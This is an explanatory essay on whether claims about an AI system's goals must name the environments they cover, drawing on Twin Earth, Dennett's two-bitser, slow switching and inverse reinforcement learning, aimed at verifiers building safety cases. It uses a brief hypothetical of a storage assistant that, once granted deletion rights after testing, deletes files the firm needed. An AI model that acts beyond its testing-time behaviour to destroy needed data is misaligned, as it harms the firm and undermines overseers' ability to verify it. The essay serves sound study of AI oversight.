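# Tying claims about an AI system's goals to the environments in which it is deployed

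## What does it mean for a goal to depend on the environment?

A claim about an AI system's goals is a claim about what the system works towards, such as answering a customer's question truthfully or keeping a server running. Developers, auditors and regulators care about such claims because a system that has behaved well so far may still have a goal that leads it to behave badly later. The claims can also be used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. For example, a developer who wants to connect an assistant to a company's email might argue, as one step in the safety case, that the assistant has no goal of passing confidential messages to outsiders.

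The simplest claim about an AI system's goals is "the system has goal G", which doesn't mention where the system is running. Whether this leaves something out is partly a question for the philosophy of mind. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about how far a person's surroundings, and not only their brain, determine what they believe and want. Most of their examples involve water, diseases and coins. These examples are useful here because "the goal depends on the environment" can mean two quite different things, and they separate the two meanings better than newer examples do.

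### Goals and their content

In philosophy, the content of a goal is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats an AI system's goals as the counterpart of human desires, that is, as attitudes towards propositions, such as the proposition that the system wins this game of chess. On this account, a thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal whose content is that the temperature is 70 degrees. A researcher who finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active inside a network does not yet know whether the network represents killing humans or refraining from it. Even after identifying the whole proposition, the researcher must still find out whether the system believes it or has it as a goal.

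This notion of a goal is weak enough to apply to a thermostat. Whether language models have desires in the full human sense is unsettled. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have desires. They think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting a goal is the best explanation of them, and they find the evidence from games only suggestive. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind and are enough for present purposes.

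According to interpretationism, a system has whatever goals the best overall interpretation of its behaviour would attribute to it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The interpreter may also consider facts outside the system. Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (his name for much the same view), imagines an idealised observer who knows every fact that ordinary people would count as evidence about a subject's beliefs, except the beliefs themselves. These facts include whether the liquid in the subject's glass is H2O or some other compound, if ordinary people think that is relevant.

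### Wide and narrow content

In his 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet that duplicates Earth molecule for molecule, including its inhabitants, except that a different substance, XYZ, fills its rivers and taps in place of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes the same as H2O, and in 1750 nobody on either planet can tell them apart. When Oscar, on Earth, says "water", he refers to H2O, while his duplicate refers to XYZ, even though the two are internally identical if we ignore the fact that human bodies are mostly water.

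Putnam was writing about language, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge pointed out that his argument also applies to thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains what this implies for desires as well as beliefs. When Oscar and his twin are thirsty, Oscar wants water and his twin wants XYZ. Oscar would drink a glass of XYZ without complaint, but on this view he would not have got what he wanted.

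Content of this sort is wide, meaning that it depends partly on the system's environment or history. Narrow content is fixed by the system's internal states alone, so any exact duplicate must share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains the contrast with a penny. Narrow content is like the penny's shape, which could not be different unless the penny itself were different. Wide content is like the penny's being in someone's pocket, which could change without any change in the penny itself.

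The environment that matters can also be other people. Burge described a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and the man would accept a doctor's correction. If the same man, internally unchanged, had lived in a community whose doctors used "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatic complaints, his belief would have been about that wider condition and might have been true. A wish to get rid of his "arthritis" would also differ between the two communities, because different cures would satisfy it.

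Not everyone accepts these verdicts. Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted on concepts such as "witch" and "phlogiston", which refer to nothing, so nothing in the environment can supply their content. If narrow content explains what those people did, he suspects that it explains what the rest of us do too. Others keep both narrow and wide content. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987 that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. If we call this function *n*, then for the thirsty twins *n*(Earth) = "I drink water" and *n*(Twin Earth) = "I drink XYZ". The twins share *n* and differ only in their context. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block replied that such a function is not content, because it has no truth conditions without a context. Similarly, *n* alone does not determine what would satisfy a goal.

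Chalmers extends the argument to machines. He writes that if externalism (the view that the environment helps to fix content) is correct, an AI system's attitudes probably depend on its environment as well as its computational structure. He also holds that all mental states have narrow content as well as wide content, and that an interpreter can usually replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose little explanatory power. That seems right for predicting what Oscar will reach for, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know which liquid he will end up with.

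### The two-bitser

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has an example that, unlike Twin Earth, requires no second planet, only a machine that can be shipped somewhere else. The machine is an American soft-drink machine with a device, which he calls a two-bitser, that accepts quarters and rejects everything else. When someone inserts a quarter, the device normally enters a certain physical state, Q, which we can read as "genuine US quarter here now". Sometimes it rejects a good quarter, and some slugs, "objects of kind K", reliably put it into state Q. We call both kinds of event mistakes, and Dennett asks what justifies that. Physics doesn't, because a slug puts the device into state Q by the same laws as a quarter does. The device counts as a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because of the purposes of the people who designed, built and use the machine.

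Now someone installs the machine in Panama. The quarter-balboa, legal tender there, looks different from a US quarter, but the coins minted between 1966 and 1984 match it in weight, thickness, diameter and material, because American mints struck them from US quarter stock. The two-bitser accepts them and does its job well for its new owner. It goes into the same physical state as before, but the move has changed which acceptances are errors.

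| Object inserted | What the device does | Verdict in the United States | Verdict in its new job in Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | accepts | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | accepts | mistake | correct |
| Slug of kind K | accepts | mistake | mistake |

The middle column, behaviour, is the same in every row and in both countries. An engineer who took the machine apart without knowing its past could not distinguish it from a "q-balber" that a factory had built to order for the Panamanian government.

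Dennett tells this story about what state Q means, but it extends easily to goals. If we say the machine aims to take genuine money, or more exactly US quarters, then in Panama an event that used to satisfy that aim now frustrates it.

According to Dennett, who credits Ruth Millikan, the timing of the switch depends on whether someone selected the device for the new job. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then the first quarter-balboa it accepts is a correct detection, even if the new owner forgot to reset a counter recording ten years of American service. If the machine went to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there means nothing in particular. Its states acquire the new meaning when somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. Two machines in Panama City could therefore be alike inside and behave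 alike but differ in what their states mean, because someone chose only one of them for the job.

Fodor and John Searle can agree with Dennett about the vending machine. They think it has only derived meaning, which comes from its users, so the meaning changes when the users change. They disagree with him about people, whose thoughts they take to have a meaning of their own. Dennett thinks the meaning of people's thoughts is derived too, with natural selection playing the role that the franchise holder plays for the machine.

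AI systems fall somewhere between the two. Fred Dretske, who shared Searle's doubts about existing computers, allowed that an artefact might acquire content of its own if it learned for a period after its creation. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between when a state is still acquiring its meaning and when that meaning is fixed, and that any such line is arbitrary. The end of a neural network's training run could serve as the line, although later updates blur it. Teleosemantic theories require a real representation to come from a selection process resembling evolution, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training also meets this condition.

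For a trained system, then, the selector could be either the training process or the customer who later picks the finished system for a job, and the two may select for different things. Suppose a developer trains a model to write persuasive advertisements and a public health office adopts it to write leaflets. Under the rule used for the two-bitser, the office's choice determines what the model's states are now for. Under a rule based on training, the states keep their old content after the office adopts the model. The two-bitser example can't show which rule is right, because the machine never learned anything.

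The example is also limited because a capable AI agent has far more ties to its setting than a coin slot does. Dennett notes elsewhere that a simple thermostat will run a refrigerator as readily as a boiler, with no change inside it, because so little ties it to either. With more kinds of input and more ways to act, it becomes specifically a room thermostat and would make a poor refrigerator control. Moving a capable AI agent to a new setting will likewise seldom leave its behaviour exactly as it was, so clean cases like Panama should be rare, and most real moves will also involve the other kind of dependence.

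### Two kinds of dependence

The Panama case is an example of *content dependence*, in which the content of the goal changes while the behaviour stays the same. In *behaviour dependence*, the system's dispositions stay the same, but a new setting causes it to behave differently.

The coin machine can illustrate this too, if it is moved to another US town where slugs of kind K are common. Its cash box, which used to hold quarters, fills up with slugs. Nobody has altered the mechanism or selected the machine for a new job, so accepting a slug is as much a mistake as before. The machine was always disposed to accept slugs, but it rarely received them in its old neighbourhood.

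In a standard example, an astronaut on the Moon easily lifts a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot lift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not make the astronaut stronger, because strength has to be compared in the same environment. Fodor's side uses the case to argue that a thing's powers are internal to it and that its surroundings affect only the results. Burge answers that we normally identify powers relative to a normal environment. For example, we distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could successfully swap one for the other. Burge's reply does not change the conclusion about the astronaut, but it suggests that people often assume a setting without stating it when they describe what a thing can do.

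For an AI system, imagine an assistant whose job is to look after a firm's file storage. During testing it has no permission to delete anything, and it produces tidy lists of old files. After launch it has the permission, and it deletes the old files, including some that the firm needed. A tester who saw only the first setting might have described its goal as reporting on old files, when "free up space" fits both settings better. It would be wrong to conclude that the goal changed at launch. Interpretationists and those who define desires by dispositions agree, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, that an agent's dispositions to act are what count in attributing desires to it, and this assistant's dispositions were the same throughout. The first description was simply mistaken. (Had the firm retrained the assistant in between, the dispositions themselves might have changed, and that would be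 a different matter again.)

Let *d* be the system's dispositions, understood as a function that gives its behaviour *d*(*e*) in each setting *e*, and let *n*(*e*) be the content of its goal in that setting. Behaviour dependence means that *d*(*e*₁) and *d*(*e*₂) differ although *d* is the same function. Content dependence means that *d*(*e*₁) and *d*(*e*₂) are the same but *n*(*e*₁) and *n*(*e*₂) differ. For the coin machine, *e* has to include who chose the device and what for, as well as the coins in circulation. The two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse because in both, something inside the system stays fixed while something else varies with the setting.

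Behaviour dependence and content dependence call for different evidence. A tester can discover behaviour dependence by running the system in the new setting, or in a good enough imitation of it. Finding content dependence requires asking what the system's words and signals refer to where it now runs, who put it there, and for what purpose. Comparing behaviour logs, however long, or inspecting the system's internals will not reveal it. Changed behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that a goal has changed, and the goal may have changed even if the behaviour has not.

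### Naming the environment

Both kinds of dependence are reasons to specify the setting in the claim, though it is debatable whether wide content strictly requires a verifier to do so. An *environment class* is the stated set of settings in which a claim is meant to hold, including the users, the tasks, the system's tools and permissions, and any other agents it deals with. An *environment-indexed claim* is a claim about a system that specifies an environment class and covers only that class.

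For the storage assistant, the unindexed claim would be "the assistant aims to keep the firm's storage in order without losing anything the firm needs". An indexed version would add "when employees of the firm give it instructions, when it can read and list files but cannot delete them, and when no other automated agent is writing to the same storage". The testing described above is at least relevant to the indexed claim, but it does not support a claim about the assistant with deletion switched on. The indexed claim does not cover that case, and it does not imply that the assistant would behave badly there. Anyone who wants to let the assistant delete files has to make a new claim and find evidence for it.

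## Must a verifier say which environments a goal claim covers?

If a system's surroundings help determine what its goals are for, there is a short argument about what a verifier, meaning anyone who certifies those goals, has to write down.

1. The content of an AI system's goals is wide.
2. A claim about the system's goals is a claim about their content.
3. The setting where the system ends up working may differ from the setting where the verifier examined it, and the difference may include facts that fix content.
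4. Therefore a claim about the system's goals must name the environments it covers.

If the same system can have goal G in one environment and a different goal in another, a verifier must say which environments a goal claim covers. Otherwise "the system has goal G" is like "it is raining", which is neither true nor false until we know where. The verifier can describe the environments generally, as in "in any Norwegian hospital", instead of listing them one by one. The verifier could even write "everywhere", but that is a very strong claim and would need equally strong evidence.

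The premises are more doubtful. All three hold for the coin machine that moved to Panama, but that is an easy case because the machine's states get their meaning from its users. For a trained AI system, someone could reasonably reject any of the three.

### Narrow content and Chalmers's three responses

Internalists reject premise 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* explains that, on their view, the contents of our attitudes depend only on properties of our bodies, such as our brains. The counterpart for a neural network would be its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its momentary activity. If internalists are right, a verifier's job would be easier, because everything that fixes the goal would be available in the laboratory. A copy of the model would have the same goals wherever it ran, so the certificate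 would only have to name the version of the model.

Chalmers treats externalism as a difficulty for a project he calls thought logging. A thought logger would use the facts about an AI system's computation to produce a running list of its goals, judgements and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A verifier would obviously like to have such a log, but Chalmers wrote in 2025 that nobody had a broad and reliable technique for producing one. If content is wide, meaning that it depends partly on the system's environment, the facts about the computation aren't enough to fill in the log.

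He suggests three ways of living with the problem. One is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the computation. But he notes that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and that sometimes nobody knows the relevant facts. Twin Earth illustrates both difficulties. In 1750 an interpreter could have compiled a detailed file on each planet's rivers, and the two files would have matched, because nobody could yet tell H2O from XYZ. Nor would the interpreter have known to include chemical composition. The verifier of an AI system usually knows more than that, but it is still hard to say which facts about a hospital determine what its scheduling assistant means by "urgent".

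Chalmers borrows a format that David Lewis proposed in 1974 for recording the attitudes of a man called Karl: Karl believes or desires, to degree *d*, at time *t*, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in context *c*. The context settles what the sentence means, but it doesn't record where Karl is. If content is wide, an entry about a deployed AI system would also need to record the system's own surroundings.

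Chalmers's next option is to report only narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability. His last option is to use environmental facts where they are available and otherwise use fairly narrow descriptions like "the clear liquid around here". Most verifiers would probably end up with this mixture, but "the clear liquid around here" refers to different liquids in different places.

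Suppose an assistant's goal is to carry out the instructions of whoever holds the administrator account. That description may well be narrow, since it would be the same in every installation and a verifier could establish it in the laboratory. Whether the goal is safe depends on who holds the account, which could be the security team at one firm and a thief with a contractor's password at another. A verifier who keeps to narrow content can therefore leave the environment out of the goal claim, but has to bring it back at the next step of the safety case, where the developer argues that a system with this goal will do no harm. This still helps, because it separates what is true of the model in every installation from what each customer has to check.

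### Content from training

Even if content is wide, premise 3 can fail, because the outside facts that fix content may all lie in the past. On the best-known view of this kind, Ruth Millikan's teleosemantic theory, what a state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it, and that function is whatever explains why natural selection favoured that system. Goldstein and Levinstein take an example from Karen Neander, who holds a similar view. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states spread because toads that had them caught more flies. The states therefore represent small, dark, moving objects. If a toad is moved to a tank where the only such objects are plastic pellets, its states no longer help it find food, but they still represent the same thing, because the move doesn't change the toad's ancestry.

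Goldstein and Levinstein apply this to language models. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors, and a configuration of weights has the function of doing whatever it does to keep the loss low. Unlike evolution, which relies on random mutations, training moves the weights directly towards lower loss. They argue that this difference doesn't matter, since both processes supply a goal and a standard for pursuing it normally or abnormally. If they are right, no change of setting after training can affect the content of the model's goals, so the verifier would have to name only the training environment.

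Saying which environments a goal claim covers is harder than it sounds. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that a bank uses to score loan applicants. They argue that its output means "high risk" because programmers labelled old cases as high or low risk and a scoring rule rewarded the network for matching the labels, not because of anything inside the network. But if Pat, one of the programmers, mistakenly labels three people who never defaulted, A, B and C, as "high risk", it becomes unclear what the output means. It still means "high risk" if Pat's intention determines the meaning, but it means "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if the meaning is the property that the cases labelled "high risk" actually share.

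The scoring rule can matter too, because log-loss pushes a network much harder than the Brier score does to avoid extreme mistakes. Suppose an applicant is high risk, but the network gives this a probability of only 0.01. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for both categories, gives a penalty of 0.99² + 0.99² ≈ 1.96. The log-loss score gives −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. If the network's probability drops to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises to about 1.996, an increase of less than 2 per cent, while the log-loss penalty rises to 3, an increase of 50 per cent.

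Cappelen and Dever then imagine that bitcoin speculators are especially hard for SmartCredit to classify. One could hold that the output stands for the simplest property that reliably gets a good Brier score against the labels, or the simplest one that reliably gets a good log-loss score. These may be different properties, such as "high risk" and "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk applicant of some other kind".

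To choose between them, Cappelen and Dever ask which reading gives the people who use the system the most knowledge. The answer depends on where they use it, for instance on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans there. A theory that began with training has brought deployment back in, and premise 3 with it. A bank in a town full of speculators might have reason to read the same output differently from a bank elsewhere. (Millikan's theory has no such consequence, since on her view users' interests don't help to fix what a state represents.)

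Training can also resume after certification. In another of Cappelen and Dever's stories, a programmer stops telling a loan-screening system which loans ended in default and starts telling it how much money each wrong verdict cost the bank. The retrained system may misjudge more loans by the old standard and still save money. Cappelen and Dever suggest that its "yes" has changed its meaning from "safe from default" to "safe from costly default", in which case it isn't really making more mistakes. If so, a certificate from before the change would now describe the wrong goal, even though the customers and loans are the same.

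The programmer finally uses the bank's overall financial health as the feedback, and no longer knows what the system is looking for. Cappelen and Dever are not satisfied with the answer that it looks for loans that improve the bank's health, because this confuses the property the system detects with the reason for detecting it. If a human loan adviser gave the same answer, we would think he was dodging the question. This is a problem for a verifier who hopes to infer a system's goal from its scoring rule, since the rule may be well documented and still leave open what the system has learned to look for.

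### Inherited meaning

Unlike SmartCredit, language models are trained on text whose words people were already using to talk about things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this history may be enough for the models' own words to refer. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. He refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be talking about anyone.

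For Mandelkern and Linzen, the important question is whether a language model belongs to such a community. They think its fluent conversation is evidence that it does, but not conclusive evidence. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* raises an objection from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. Kripke held that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people it came from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has borrowed only the sound of the name. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that an implicit intention would be enough, of the kind we attribute to small children, and they leave open whether language models have it.

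Cappelen and Dever are less optimistic about applying Kripke's theory as it stands. They find nothing in SmartCredit's history that resembles naming something or intending to follow other people's usage, and conclude that philosophers have modelled their theories too closely on human beings. They propose that training against labelled cases can serve the same function for SmartCredit that naming serves for us. Mandelkern and Linzen think the existing theories may already fit language models. The disagreement matters to a verifier mainly because it affects which records to keep. A bank would need SmartCredit's labels and scoring rule, while the developer of a language model would need to know whose writing the model learned from.

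Mandelkern and Linzen's thesis is about words. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and they don't discuss goals. To apply the thesis to goals, we have to assume that when a model represents a goal in words or receives it in written instructions, the goal gets its content from those words. This assumption seems plausible for many goals of present-day assistants. If it holds, the environment to name is a linguistic community.

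In the United States a public school is free and run by the state, while in England the term usually means one of the older fee-paying schools. Suppose a London charity gives a model the goal of steering grants towards public schools, and the model's training text came from both countries. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a language model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could make what its words refer to largely indeterminate. If so, there may be no fact about which schools the goal is for until something about the deployment settles it. A verifier who certifies that "the system aims to fund public schools" therefore has to say whether the term is meant in its American or its English sense.

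What a word means can depend on a community's living members as well as its past. Hilary Putnam observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they use the word for whatever tree the experts use it for. If the meanings of a model's words depend on experts in the same way, then the content of a medical AI assistant's goal of treating a certain disease could change when doctors change which cases count as that disease, even if nobody has changed the model.

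### Slow switching

When a system does move from one community or environment to another, it may be impossible to say when its content changes. Philosophers know this problem from slow switching, a thought experiment that Tyler Burge discussed in 1988 and Paul Boghossian in 1989. Someone moves Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he never finds out. When he asks for water the next morning, he still means H2O, because he has only ever used the word on Earth. After many years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with neighbours who call it "water", he seems to mean XYZ, though Boghossian noted that he might also keep the old concept. The change didn't happen on any particular day, and Oscar didn't notice it.

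Cappelen and Dever borrow a similar case from Gareth Evans that doesn't need a second planet. A youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Years later another man settles there, and the old villagers take him for Turnip. At first, most of their beliefs about "Turnip" come from the youth, and they are mistaken about who the newcomer is. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the main source of those beliefs, and eventually the name refers to him.

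Cappelen and Dever give the example of a system that assesses the American economy. The system starts out using data from the whole country but gradually concentrates on California, perhaps because the Californian data are the most predictive. It continues to report that "the economy" is doing well or badly. They think that whether "the economy" now refers to California's economy depends on what the system's users want to know and what they do with the answers. They also think that a reference can shift without any new data, if users come to care about different parts of the information the system already has.

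A verifier's certificate may therefore expire without expiring at any particular moment. Setting a review date, say after one year, would be a sensible precaution, but the content doesn't change on that date. It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations is not much like Oscar after his years on Twin Earth, though one that keeps notes or learns from its users is more like him. Cappelen and Dever's version is harder to rule out, because in it the users alone can cause the shift.

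Asking the system won't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes how critics use slow switching to argue that, if externalism is true, people can't know their own thoughts by introspection. Burge replied that the judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" includes the thought it is about, so it is correct before and after the switch. That may save Oscar's self-knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone learn which liquid he means. Similarly, a system's report "my goal is to supply water" could be correct on both planets.

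Boghossian thought that this kind of self-knowledge was at best "hollow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains that it would not protect Oscar from simple errors of logic. If he uses one word for two concepts, he may combine a memory about H2O with an observation about XYZ and draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. An AI system that has worked in two settings could make the same mistake, and its own account of its reasoning would still look consistent.

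### Is behaviour all that matters?

An engineer might object to premise 2, or at least to its importance. Oscar and his twin reach for the same glass, so if a safety case is meant to predict what a system will do, why should it matter which liquid the system wants? The verifier could make claims about behaviour instead of about the content of goals.

Chalmers accepts that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, perhaps with some facts about how it interacts with its environment, and that these predictions would often be better than those based on goals. But he thinks that people may be unable to follow these predictions, and that they leave out why the system acted and miss useful generalisations.

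Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrates the point about generalisations with imaginary Martians who know enough physics to predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Verifiers need patterns of this kind. Knowing that an agent won't leak a file by one particular sequence of commands isn't much use if a thousand other sequences would leak it.

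This is a good reason to talk about goals, but it doesn't show that goals must have wide content, since a narrow description of what Oscar wants predicts his behaviour just as well. So the engineer is right that a verifier can avoid premise 2, either by predicting behaviour or by describing goals narrowly.

The objection defeats the argument from wide content, but the verifier must still name environments, because a system's behaviour and the harm it does both depend on the setting. The storage assistant, for example, began deleting files once it had permission to. And if XYZ is poisonous to people from Earth, a system that fills their glasses with the local clear liquid will be harmless on Earth and deadly on Twin Earth.

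Dennett's essay also suggests that content and behaviour will seldom diverge in a sophisticated system. He starts with a simple thermostat, which has so few connections to its surroundings that we can safely attribute to it only the belief that some A is too F. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, fewer interpretations of its internal states fit, until in practice only one is left, though in principle there are always others. Dennett credits John McCarthy with comparing this to code-breaking, where the more enciphered text we have, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both work.

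Dennett argues that if someone moves such a system to a different environment, it will register the difference and change its internal state. Likewise, we would "change state dramatically on arrival" at Twin Earth unless it were a virtual replica of Earth. This weakens premise 3, since most moves that affected content would also change the system's behaviour or internal states.

It doesn't refute the premise, for two reasons. First, Dennett himself says that the interpretation of a belief is incomplete without facts about where the believer is. If you believe that the boiler is on, only your location makes that belief about the boiler in your own cellar and not its twin on Twin Earth. Second, software developers routinely make the kind of virtual replicas that people face only in thought experiments, such as copies of live databases for testing programs. An agent that can't tell the copy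 from the original is in Oscar's position. Its goal of keeping "the customer table" intact is about a harmless copy during the test and about real customers' records afterwards.

The other reason is that a verifier has more to check when a system adapts to its surroundings. Dennett expects the system to operate effectively in its new internal state, but it can do so in pursuit of the wrong goal. A verifier who examined the old state also has no direct evidence about the new one. As agents become more sophisticated, verifiers are less likely to misunderstand them because the content of an unchanged internal state has shifted, and more likely to misunderstand them because the state itself has changed.

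The environment a verifier has to name thus depends on the theory of content, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A verifier would be prudent to record both the training history and the deployment setting, and to re-examine the claim if any of the events in the right-hand column below occurs.

| Theory of content | Environment to be named | Event that voids the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Informational theories: what a state tracks in its current surroundings | The deployment setting, including the things that set off the system's internal states | Different things start to set off the same states |
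| Users' selection, as with the coin machine | The job for which someone chose the system | Someone chooses it for a different job |
| Training history, on Millikan's model | The training data, labels and scoring rule | Further training, or new feedback |
| Inherited meaning | The linguistic community behind the training text, and its experts | Retraining on another community's text, long use in another community, or a change in expert usage |
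| Main source of information, as users' interests determine it | The data that the system receives, and what its users want to know | A gradual shift in either, with no clear date |
| Narrow content | None for the goal itself, but the deployment setting for what the goal picks out there | A change inside the system; for what the goal picks out, a change of setting |
| No claim about content, only predictions of behaviour | The settings that the predictions cover | The system changes, or starts work in a setting outside them |

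## What can behaviour across several environments reveal about a goal?

The storage assistant seemed to have the goal of reporting on old files until the firm let it delete them. One change of environment was enough to correct that description. If a verifier watched a system in many environments, could they eventually determine its goal, or would several possible goals always fit its behaviour?

The field of inverse reinforcement learning studies this question. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent can reach, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour. The reward function represents the agent's goal, but it also ranks the outcomes that fall short of the best one.

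*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) motivates the problem with an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that fits their past behaviour may fail to predict how they will respond to a new policy. To predict that, an economist needs to know what people are trying to achieve. A verifier has the same reason to want to know an AI system's goal as well as its past behaviour.

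### The rewards that fit one environment

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions are consistent with an agent's behaviour in a single environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition as follows. An environment *E* consists of *d* states, a set of actions, the probabilities P_a of moving from each state to each other state under action *a*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. A policy π picks an action for every state, and P_π contains the resulting probabilities of moving. If *R* lists the reward for arriving at each state, then π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

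(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is a list of values, one for each state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted rewards that the agent will collect from there if it follows π. If we call this list *V*, the condition becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV. In other words, whatever state the agent is in, its usual action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

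In a world with two states, for example, the agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other, and γ is 0.8. We see it stay in state 1 and switch from state 2 to state 1. The value of state 1 is then R₁/(1 − 0.8) = 5R₁, and the value of state 2 is R₂ + 0.8 × 5R₁ = R₂ + 4R₁. The condition requires 5R₁ ≥ R₂ + 4R₁, which simplifies to R₁ ≥ R₂. We can therefore conclude only that the reward in state 1 is at least as high as the reward in state 2.

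Amin and Singh write K(E, π) for the set of reward functions that satisfy the condition and stay within fixed upper and lower limits. They call each pair of an environment E and an observed policy π an experiment. After several experiments, the remaining candidates are the reward functions that belong to every set K, so a new experiment can rule out candidates but cannot add any.

This assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, even those it never visits, but logs of real behaviour record only what it did in the states it visited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the observer sees only where an optimal agent goes, the rewards elsewhere can be almost anything, as long as they would not have made a detour worthwhile. For example, if an assistant never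 opened the payroll folder during testing, a verifier can conclude only that opening it wasn't worthwhile in that environment.

### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every state's reward or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change what an agent does. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences on different scales.

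K also contains a constant reward function, however many experiments are run, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values all states equally. Amin and Singh group this case with the choice of units as *representational unidentifiability*, which no experiment can remove. They therefore count an inference as successful if it recovers the reward function up to scale and shift whenever the agent has any preferences. This standard seems reasonable for a verifier too, because an indifferent system would be very unlikely to keep a server running in fifty different environments by chance, although K alone cannot rule that out.

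*Experimental unidentifiability*, the more serious kind, occurs when two reward functions lead to different behaviour in an environment the observer hasn't tried. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a small maze that takes the shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts, and stays there. Perhaps *x* is the only square with any reward. Or another square, *y*, might have a smaller reward, in which case the agent would go through *y* whenever *y* was on one of the shortest paths to *x*. The observed behaviour fits both explanations.

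Moving the walls distinguishes between them. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that *y* has some reward. In a third, the agent heads for *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

We can put numbers on this by assuming a discount factor of 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, and no reward on any other square. Rewards that start 4 steps from now then count for 0.8⁴ of their full amount, and those that start 11 steps from now for 0.8¹¹. An agent that prefers *y* at 4 steps to *x* at 11 must satisfy 0.8⁴y ≥ 0.8¹¹x, so *y* is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, of *x*. If the agent still chose *x* when *x* was 10 steps away and *y* was 4, then *y* is worth at most 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, of *x*. An observer who began without knowing whether *y* mattered at all would now know its value relative to *x* to within a fairly narrow range.

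### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh ask how many experiments it would take to find the whole reward function. They first imagine an observer who can build any environment on the given states, including one where a single action moves the agent from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner. This observer can work in two stages.

The first stage resembles a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or jump to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values more. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer runs a second tournament to find the worst state.

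In the second stage, the agent can either stay in each remaining state or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. The observer improves the odds for the next experiment if the agent stays and worsens them if it gambles. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's value on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

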